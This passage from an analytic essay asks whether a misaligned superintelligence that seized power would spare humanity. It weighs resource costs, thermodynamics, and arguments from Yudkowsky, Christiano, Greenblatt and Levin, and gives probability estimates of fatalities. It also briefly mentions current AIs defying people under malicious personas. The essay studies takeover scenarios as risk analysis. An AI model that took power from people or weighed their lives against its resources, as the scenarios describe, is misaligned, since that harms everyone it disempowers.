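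Slowing an emulation down reduces its power but doesn't usually reduce the energy needed for a given amount of experience. Eighty years of experience that draws 14 MW at normal speed takes 3.5 × 10¹⁶ joules, whether the emulation runs for eighty years or a million. Reversible hardware is an exception, because slower gates waste less energy. Bennett and colleagues add that this saving eventually stops if errors occur at a constant rate, because a slower computer has to correct more errors per operation. An operation that takes time *t* then uses energy *a*/*t* + *bt*, where *a* measures the friction and *b* the energy needed to correct errors. This total is lowest when *t* = √(*a*/*b*), and running any slower increases it.

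### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues propose that an advanced civilisation might gather resources, pause, and do most of its computing in the very distant future, when the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, after the summer dormancy of some animals, and offer it as a possible reason we see no aliens.

The background radiation cools as the universe expands. By one calculation, it will reach a permanent minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by the accelerating expansion, in 1.4 trillion years. If computers must release their heat into this background, a joule will then be enough to erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. Converting the Earth's mass to energy would then power more computing than converting the whole observable universe would today.

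Nobody could achieve all of that gain. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum tunnelling causes more errors than heat does, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest it might be reasonable to start computing at that temperature, after about 270 billion years. A joule would still support hundreds of millions of times more computation than it does at today's background temperature. Near the final temperature, getting rid of the heat from a single erased bit would take 10¹⁷ years.

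Dormant people would not experience the wait, which makes it easier to accept even for someone who prefers good things soon. But their archive would have to survive. If it had a one in a trillion chance of destruction each year, it would have a 76 percent chance of lasting 270 billion years. A successor that accepted the argument would also give up far more than it seems by keeping people alive or running now, because the same energy could support hundreds of millions of times as much thought later.

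Bennett and colleagues reply that the argument is about the wrong resource. Computers use up negentropy, the difference between a system's present entropy and the most it could hold. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any background temperature. In their example, a heat engine running between a hot object and a colder one can power the erasures and put the resulting entropy into the colder object until both reach the same temperature. If the objects start with total entropy *S* and end with the maximum *S*max, the number of bits erased is at most (*S*max − *S*) / (*k* ln 2), which doesn't depend on the temperature of the universe.

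Today's universe is full of objects far from equilibrium, so a civilisation could use them now without losing anything. On this account, waiting would help only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up the disequilibrium in it. Even then, it could wall off some of the background radiation and use that as a new cold object for as long as it had spare matter to build walls. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is a further reason to take control of matter early.

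The reply is convincing about the thermodynamics, but it assumes that the civilisation handles its entropy carefully. A successor that let its waste heat escape into space would give up some future computing, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge. For emulations that run on sunlight, the loss seems negligible. Starlight that nobody collects escapes into space anyway, so using it to run people now would reduce future computing only if the successor could otherwise have stopped the Sun from burning. Even then the loss would be small, since Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a star radiates away less than a tenth of a percent of its mass in its lifetime.

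## Whether so small a share would be paid, and for which option

Whether humanity would survive depends on what the successor wants, and so does the choice between living people, emulations and archives. Some people infer that humanity would survive because preserving it would take so small a share of the successor's resources, but the size of the share is not enough to show this. A patient successor that expanded through the reachable universe would lose about two parts in 10¹¹ of it by waiting a month. Powering comfortable habitats for eight billion people would take six trillionths of the Sun's output. Figures without a source are new calculations.

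### The argument in steps

Let *s* be the share of a successor's resources that keeping humanity would take, and *w* the largest share it would give up for that purpose. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Keeping humanity is very cheap, so *s* is about a billionth or less.
2. The successor has at least a slight reason to keep humans, so *w* is probably more than a billionth.
3. A successor pays for anything it values above the cost, so it pays if *w* is greater than *s*.
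4. Therefore it keeps humanity.

The earlier sections mostly support step 1 for a patient successor without rivals. Step 3 is true almost by definition. Most of the dispute is about step 2.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues against a version that leaves out step 2. Yudkowsky wrote the essay, which also supplied the earlier dollar comparison, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI progress argue that the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault has $170 billion and still won't give you $77, the same fraction of his wealth as the Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Even if Arnault spent it all on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many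 more possible things than that. Yudkowsky accepts that 800 GW would keep everyone's bodies running if something wanted to do it, but he argues that having vast resources wouldn't make a superintelligence want to.

*If Anyone Builds It* compares keeping humanity alive to keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house, which you could easily do but almost certainly don't. Most people also don't give the nearest anthill the small amount of sugar that would keep it well fed. On this view, an AI would keep people alive only if it cared about that, or about its consequences, more than about anything else it could do with the 800 GW.

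Humans might not be able to pay for their own upkeep by working. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the hours that one country needs to make its hot dogs and buns from 26 to 25, and the other's from 50 to 45. But the law compares trading with leaving each other alone, and a successor could also take humans' land and sunlight. The best conventional chips might do a brain's tasks on about 3 watts, so the 2,000 watts that keep one person alive at the bare standard could run nearly 700 artificial workers.

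The dispute assumes that the successor wants all the sunlight it can get. Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep building AIs that try harder, because those solve harder problems and earn more. If one escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, its makers would call it a failure and build another. He adds that even a lazy AI might build energetic ones to do its work. His argument seems right about the long run if development continues freely, because one AI that wanted all the sunlight would be enough, unless the others stopped it.

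### Gifts and things people already have

A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* points out that Arnault has given away sums in the tens of millions of dollars, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another commenter estimates his total giving at around $100 million. That is 0.06 percent of his $170 billion, or 1.3 million times the share in Yudkowsky's comparison.

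Bernard Arnault chooses who receives his donations. He has donated towards rebuilding Notre-Dame and to French food kitchens, but none of that money goes to a stranger who asks him for $77. His giving is evidence that a rich agent may have generous motives, but it doesn't show that such an agent would be generous to humanity.

Another objection is that humans would only be asking to keep the Earth and sunlight they already have, not asking for a gift. The commenter who raises this thinks the real Arnault would agree to such a request. People generally treat taking something from its owner as worse than refusing to give it. The request is also easier to grant consistently, because only those who already exist and hold something can make it.

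The objection is a fair criticism of the example, but the argument still fails without step 2, because a successor that gives no weight to prior possession loses the same amount of sunlight either way. Respecting property is itself a motive the successor would need to have. Property rights might also be hard to honour between very unequal parties. Another comment compares humans in this position to dogs with property rights, who would soon be cheated of everything they owned, and suggests a guaranteed income instead.

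### The case for slight kindness

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has made the best-known case that step 2 is plausible. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping existing weaker agents get what they want. Humans have some kindness in this sense. They kill cows when it serves their other goals, but not for arbitrarily small gains, and Christiano thinks humanity collectively would spend well over a millionth of its resources on what weaker creatures want. He asks why we should be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than that.

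Christiano puts a trillionth of what humanity has at only $100 a year for the whole species, which matches world output of about $120 trillion. People already spend more than $100 a year on protecting the environment, and he thinks they would also spend more than that to help aliens, or out of respect for gods they doubt exist.

Humans are only one example of an intelligent species, but Christiano argues that the example wasn't chosen for its kindness, since any species that built powerful machines would wonder whether the machines would spare it. AIs also learn from human writing, and their developers train them to behave in ways people like.

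He adds that minds seem to have many separate preferences, and that each is another chance for kindness. If a successor has *n* independent preferences, each with probability *q* of being kind in the relevant way, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With a thousand preferences, that chance is 63 percent if *q* is one in a thousand and 0.1 percent if *q* is one in a million. If the preferences had equal weight, a thousandth of the resources would go to a single kind one, a million times what sparing the Earth might take. So the result depends almost entirely on *q*, which nobody has measured.

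Soares thinks *q* is very small, because there are many ways to care about the wishes of weaker creatures and most would go badly for humans. For example, a successor might grant people's wishes as stated and let them ruin themselves. He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but he would rather spend it on helping the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. A successor can likewise spend even a very small sum on something else if it finds a slightly better use.

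Christiano replies that when most people try to help a creature and it hates the help, they try something else. Nobody needs a complete theory of what is good for cows to see that cows don't want to die. In response, Soares moved a little towards thinking that a randomly chosen AI might preserve existing people but change them in ways it preferred, a form of survival that many people would dread.

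*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* extends Christiano's argument by comparing AIs trained on human data to people who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and could protect it safely with almost no sacrifice. It adds that factory farms treat animals badly because the animals are useful, whereas a mature successor would have no use for humans and so no reason to mistreat them as a side effect. A commenter objects that humans have treated indigenous peoples badly and driven other species extinct. In many of those cases, sparing the victims would have meant giving up valuable land, so this record is better evidence of how humans act when kindness requires a large sacrifice than when it requires a small one. But it also includes plenty of harm that humans could have avoided with little sacrifice.

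Competition between AIs might eliminate those that are slightly kind, but probably only in the early stages. Suppose one AI gives up a billionth of its growth in every doubling and its rival gives up nothing. The kind AI would fall to half its rival's size after almost 700 million doublings, but growing from one kilogram to the mass of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe takes fewer than 200. A month's delay at the start would matter much more. If industry doubles every six months, that delay would leave the kind AI 11 percent behind its rival at every later date, which could decide a race between them.

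### Greenblatt's prices and probabilities

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt takes a position between the two camps. He expects that if misaligned AIs (ones that go badly against their developers' intentions) seized power, large numbers of people would die but humanity probably wouldn't go extinct. He ranks sparing the Earth as the option that takes the most resources, followed by keeping people physically alive, and then keeping them only as emulations.

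At Ord's rate of loss, one part in five billion a year, each of Greenblatt's estimates corresponds to a delay and a number of stars:

| Option | Greenblatt's estimate | Share | Delay | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing the Earth | Under a billionth | < 10⁻⁹ | < 5 years | < 2 trillion |
| Keeping people physically alive | Probably under a month | < 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | < 1 month | < 30 billion |
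| Emulations only | Perhaps a trillionth | 10⁻¹² | 2 days | 2 billion |

The last row looks too low if the successor has to scan people before it can expand. Learning to scan a human brain reliably would probably take many months. To lose only two days, the successor would have to keep people alive somewhere, or preserve their brains, while it developed the scanning. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says that rounding people up for shelters and rounding them up for scanning would cause comparable delays. The successor could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then build them, move people in, and continue expanding.

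After the initial delay, upkeep hardly matters to a successor that has the reachable universe. Greenblatt remarks that giving humans an entire star permanently would be negligible compared with that delay. One star is about 5 × 10⁻²² of all the stars in reach, some 30 billion times less than the share lost to a month's delay.

Greenblatt originally thought there was about an 85 percent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together these give roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After accounting for deaths during the takeover and AIs that want to harm people, Greenblatt expected about half of all people to die and put the chance of extinction at 25 percent.

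Greenblatt is less hopeful in later comments, giving a 35 percent chance that AIs intrinsically care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion on keeping humans alive. Greenblatt gives a 75 percent chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AIs care about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. These figures can't be combined as if they were independent, which would give 84 percent, because the second is conditional and Greenblatt agrees that the two are linked. If humans turned out not to care about rescuing others in this position, both should fall. Greenblatt also raised, from about 25 percent to 35 percent, the estimated chance that rapid industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity.

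### When a slight motive isn't enough

Two of Greenblatt's exceptions came up earlier. A successor may be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or it may be racing other AIs. The third is that it may never get round to preserving humanity. People and organisations rarely act on very low priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even those that would take very few resources, because just deciding to act takes attention. A successor running an industrial expansion across a whole planet might be better at handling such minor tasks, and Greenblatt thinks this kind of neglect is possible but unlikely.

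Human resistance would add to the burden of upkeep. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that humans who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin thinks it unlikely that people would die merely as a side effect of industrial expansion. The AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly and have a "Goldilocks-level" preference for keeping humans alive. This preference would have to be strong enough for the AI to choose a probably costlier, non-lethal way of taking power, yet too weak to stop it killing billions as collateral damage. Levin therefore expects either few deaths or almost total extermination, and estimates a 63 percent chance that under 1 percent of people die, 8 percent for something in between, and 29 percent for extinction or a few survivors in a kind of zoo. If AIs do take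 over, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent.

This is a serious objection for an AI only slightly stronger than humanity, but it weakens as the AI's advantage grows, because guarding people takes less of its resources. Ten artificial guards per person, each matching a brain at its tasks, would draw 7 to 100 kilowatts on 2026 hardware, more than the person's own life support at the bare standard. On the best conventional chips, they might draw 30 watts.

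Levin also doubts that weighing gains and losses would determine the AI's behaviour at all. Current AIs that defy people often do so after lapsing into a confused or malicious persona, and a successor with similar faults might kill people even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

### A billionth can still be a galaxy

One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thinks the argument wrongly assumes that a successor that cares slightly about humans would spend a small share of its resources on them. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, you don't spend 1 percent of your fruit budget on apples, you spend it all on peaches. Similarly, a successor that has to give up a whole galaxy to keep the Earth will weigh that against what else it could do with a hundred billion stars.

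Greenblatt replies that this describes a slight preference, whereas the argument needs a successor willing to spend a certain fraction of its resources on humans however rich it becomes. Let *R* be everything the successor could otherwise use, and *f* the small fraction of *R* that keeping humanity would take. Suppose the successor values resources linearly, so a second galaxy is worth as much to it as the first, and keeping humanity is worth the same to it as an amount *v* of resources. It would then give up the fraction only if *fR* is less than *v*, which fails once *R* is large enough. If it instead has diminishing returns, suppose its satisfaction is ln *R*, plus a bonus *b* if humanity survives. Giving up the fraction lowers ln *R* by about *f*, so it would keep humanity if *b* is greater than *f*, however large *R* is.

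| How the successor values resources | It pays a fixed amount *c* if | It accepts a delay that loses a fraction *f* if |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly | *v* > *c* | *v* > *fR* |
| With diminishing returns | *b* > *c*/*R* | *b* > *f* |

A larger universe makes a fixed amount easier to give up only in the second row. It makes a delay harder for a linear successor to accept, because the same delay loses more. To accept a month's delay, such a successor would have to value humanity more than about 30 billion stars. If it could keep people without any delay, it would only have to value them more than the six trillionths of one star needed to power comfortable habitats. Whether a linear successor would spare people therefore depends almost entirely on whether doing so slows it down.

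We don't know which row is more realistic, because nobody has evidence about the values of superintelligent minds. The commenter thinks that diminishing returns describe people, and committees of competing interests, better than AIs trained by trial and error. Yudkowsky suspects that goals covering the whole world are simpler than goals with built-in limits. Greenblatt doesn't find it obvious that advanced minds would value only the final arrangement of matter, and notes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. A successor could also have mostly linear goals and a rule against killing that it doesn't weigh against them.

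The same commenter offers a toy model in which an AI decides what to make of each galaxy, and usually but not always picks what it values most. Suppose it picks "a preserved Earth" with a probability of one in a billion. Over 20 billion galaxies, it would choose about 20 preserved Earths. If it had to make that unlikely choice twice for each Earth, the expected number would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁸. Slight caring that shows up in a quick answer may therefore have almost no effect on a long plan. The model assumes that the AI chooses independently and at random each time, but a successor that could commit itself to a plan wouldn't choose that way.

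### What else a person's matter could compute

Another objection there starts from the maximum computing speed of a kilogram of matter, which the commenter puts at 10³⁵ operations a second or more. If a minimally comfortable life takes a hundred times a person's weight, or 8 tonnes, then each second of that life keeps the matter from doing about 10³⁹ operations. All the world's present computers together would take about three billion years to do that many.

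The number looks large mainly because the units are small. Every other kilogram in the universe could compute just as fast, so a person's share of the total stays the same. Energy would also run out long before matter. If each operation erased one bit at the Landauer limit at room temperature, the 8 tonnes would draw 2.3 × 10¹⁸ watts, 13 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Sun's entire output could power only about 1.3 trillion kilograms of such computers, the mass of an asteroid less than a kilometre across. A successor that relied on sunlight would have far more matter than it could power, so the 8 tonnes would be worth almost nothing to it.

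A person's power use is then the better measure of what the successor gives up. Under the Landauer limit, the bare standard's 2,000 watts could be used to erase at most 7 × 10²³ bits a second, about a thousand trillion times fewer than 10³⁹. Reversible computers could avoid this limit, but they save energy by running slowly, which makes such speeds harder to reach.

Another commenter notes that anyone who accepts the objection should presumably also conclude that humans, after enough reflection, would replace themselves with computers. Someone replying in the same thread asks whether humans who found aliens living on a planet they loved would destroy them for the materials. Some commenters think humans might, at least if the aliens were strange enough, or that humans would upload the aliens against their will for the benefits.

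### Everyone else who could ask

In one reply to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, people beg a far-future AI called GPT-100 for the Earth. GPT-100 answers that humans are only one of its many predecessors, and that if it gave them an Earth, all the GPT-99s would want one, and then all the GPT-98s. A successor might see no reason to put humans' claim first, even though humans seem special to themselves.

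Suppose a successor set aside a millionth of its resources for all such claims and divided it equally. With a thousand claimants, each would get a billionth, enough to spare the Earth by Greenblatt's estimate. With a million, each would get a trillionth, which might be enough to run emulations but not to spare the planet. As the number of claimants grew, a successor would therefore switch to options that need fewer resources before it gave up on preserving humanity in any form. If it cared equally about an unlimited number of things, humanity's share would be too small for any option.

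Leaving Earth alone would spare nearly all of its species at once. According to a comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an AI that valued whales and chimpanzees as much as people would need far more resources, but this is true only if it has to build a habitat or an emulation for each species. So the more a successor cares about other life on Earth, the better the option of leaving the planet alone looks.

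A successor could also consider only the claims of beings that already exist. Christiano's definition of kindness includes this limit, as does the plea to keep what one already has. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that a successor would keep the limit after reflection, because it might decide that beings alive when it took over deserve no more consideration than better ones it could create. Christiano considers this view typically utilitarian and doubts that most people would come to share it, however long they thought about it.

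### Motives that an archive could satisfy

If a successor wanted to keep humanity out of curiosity, or for data about how evolved minds work, an archive would serve most of that purpose. Brain maps of all eight billion people would weigh about 15 tonnes if stored as protected DNA, and a researcher wouldn't need them all, since each additional person usually adds little after the first million. The successor could run a few emulations whenever it had a question, then pause them.

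A curious successor would have reason to keep the originals until it knows what to record. A preserved brain holds more information than a scan of it, and a living society holds customs, languages and relationships that no single brain contains. Living people also keep producing new information, though a successor interested only in that could keep only a small town.

A successor might instead value the survival of humanity without valuing anyone in particular. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes how a stingy one could skip uploading and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs playing the part of humans in the first society. Everyone now alive would die. A successor with this motive would store genomes rather than brains, and might not need to collect any, because laboratories have already sequenced a great many people.

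A successor that cares about something to do with humans may still not keep them alive or treat them well. The way to satisfy a liking for humans with the fewest resources may not involve humans. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that a plush toy can satisfy someone's wish for a pet. Similarly, an AI that had learned to enjoy human conversation might build something that talked better than people do. A badly aimed preference could also lead to much worse outcomes, such as people kept permanently drugged, and some commenters worry more about fates worse than death than about extinction.

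### Trade with other civilisations

Greenblatt expects trade to matter somewhat more than the AI's own kindness. A successor might meet aliens who would give it something in return for keeping humanity intact. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Or it might suspect that it is in a simulation whose owners reward AIs for sparing their makers. Greenblatt notes that a small fraction of civilisations might offer enough, even if most had better uses for their resources.

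Curious buyers might accept an archive, and Yudkowsky has mentioned the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Others might pay only if people had been free to live as they wished. One commenter imagines buyers who would prefer an untouched copy from the time of the takeover to a population that had developed for millions of years under poor conditions. The commenter thinks that, with so many possible buyers, the winning offer is unlikely to match what present humans want.

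Greenblatt finds it surprising that the highest bidder would want something people considered nearly as bad as death. Some buyers may also pay specifically to prevent that outcome. The disagreement is partly about what distant civilisations value, for which there is no evidence, and partly about what the successor will know when it has to decide. It won't know whether aliens exist, and it may not know whether acausal trade makes sense.

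An archive would often suit a trade in which the successor is rewarded only on delivery, since preserved brains can be stored until then with very little power. But if the promised reward were for living people, the successor would have no reason to substitute the archive for them. Greenblatt agrees that paused emulations count as dead if nobody ever restarts them, but he expects that a successor that had made them would run them if it had any motive at all, because running some would take such a tiny share of cosmic resources.

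### Respect for what people want

Most people want to go on living, see their families and bring up children, and being stored in an archive gives them none of this. Emulation might give it to those who regard their emulation as themselves. One commenter thinks most people would accept uploading after a month's thought. Another expects many religious people to find the idea of an alien zoo more frightening than ordinary death.

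A successor could ask people which option they want, but their answers mean little if the successor controls the alternatives. In one commenter's example, it offers people death, a hard life on a damaged planet, or emulation with a thousand times the standard of living. Most would choose emulation, but it is doubtful that this counts as real agreement. A fairer offer would let people refuse and keep roughly what they have now.

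A successor that respects refusals would have a reason to reconsider the option that takes the most resources, even if only a few thousand people refuse to leave the Earth, because the other options can't honor those refusals. A successor with only slight respect for refusals might still compromise, for example by providing shelters for people who refuse emulation, and many of those people would feel that it had ignored what they asked for.

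### Keeping options open

A successor unsure what it values, or what future buyers will want, has a reason to avoid steps it can't reverse. A living person's brain can later be preserved, scanned and emulated. Returning an emulation to a living body would take technology nobody has, and a stored genome can only produce a new person. Archives of humans also leave out the rest of the biosphere.

One commenter argues that uploads keep more options open, because the successor could sell them to the widest range of buyers and rebuild the Solar System later if somebody wanted it. This argument holds only for buyers who accept a reconstruction. The successor could upload living people at any time, so keeping them alive loses no future sales except to buyers who want an unchanged copy of the present. It could satisfy some of those buyers too by storing genomes, recordings and the brains of people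 who die naturally.

Suppose the successor has a probability *p* of later finding living humans worth a share *u* of its resources, and archives would provide none of that value. Keeping people alive is then worthwhile if *pu* is greater than the share of resources it gives up to do so. If it gives up a month and *p* is one in a thousand, *u* has to exceed 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. For a successor that discounts the future at 3 percent a year, the same delay takes away a quarter of one percent of everything it hopes to gain. With the same probability, humans would have to be worth more than twice its entire resources, so it wouldn't wait.

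### When a small gap in price decides

Sparing the Earth may take a thousand times the resources of keeping emulations, but the difference is only about a billionth of the successor's total resources. Whether a successor would choose to save that billionth depends on how much better sparing the Earth serves its purpose.

If the successor wants information and an archive would serve just as well, it will choose the archive even if the saving is one part in 10²⁰. If it wants to respect people's wishes and would give up as much as a millionth of its resources to do so fully, the saving from emulating people instead of sparing the Earth is a thousandth of what that goal is worth to it. It will therefore spare the Earth if doing so satisfies people's wishes even 0.1 percent better than emulation would.

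The gap also matters if the share of resources the successor would give up falls between what the two options need. By Greenblatt's estimate, a ten-billionth would be enough for emulations, but it might not be enough for the Earth. Christiano puts the threshold in the same range. He thinks that at a trillionth it matters whether people end up stored and run later, but that at a billionth they don't have to die at all.

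As a rough illustration, suppose the share of its resources a successor would give up is equally likely to fall within any power of ten between 10⁻²⁰ and 1. It would then have a 45 percent chance of being willing to spare the Earth, a 15 percent chance of being willing to run emulations but not spare the Earth, and a 40 percent chance of refusing both. The starting range is arbitrary, and a lower bottom end would make refusal more likely. But the two options differ by only three powers of ten, which is a small part of any very wide range, so that difference would usually matter less than whether the successor cares at all.

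These estimates are for a patient successor with mature technology, and the options can rank differently for one that has just taken over. It would have today's power supply and no working brain scans, and each emulation would draw 14 megawatts. Leaving people outdoors would take less equipment than any other way of keeping them alive, as long as the successor's industry left the air, water and farmland usable.
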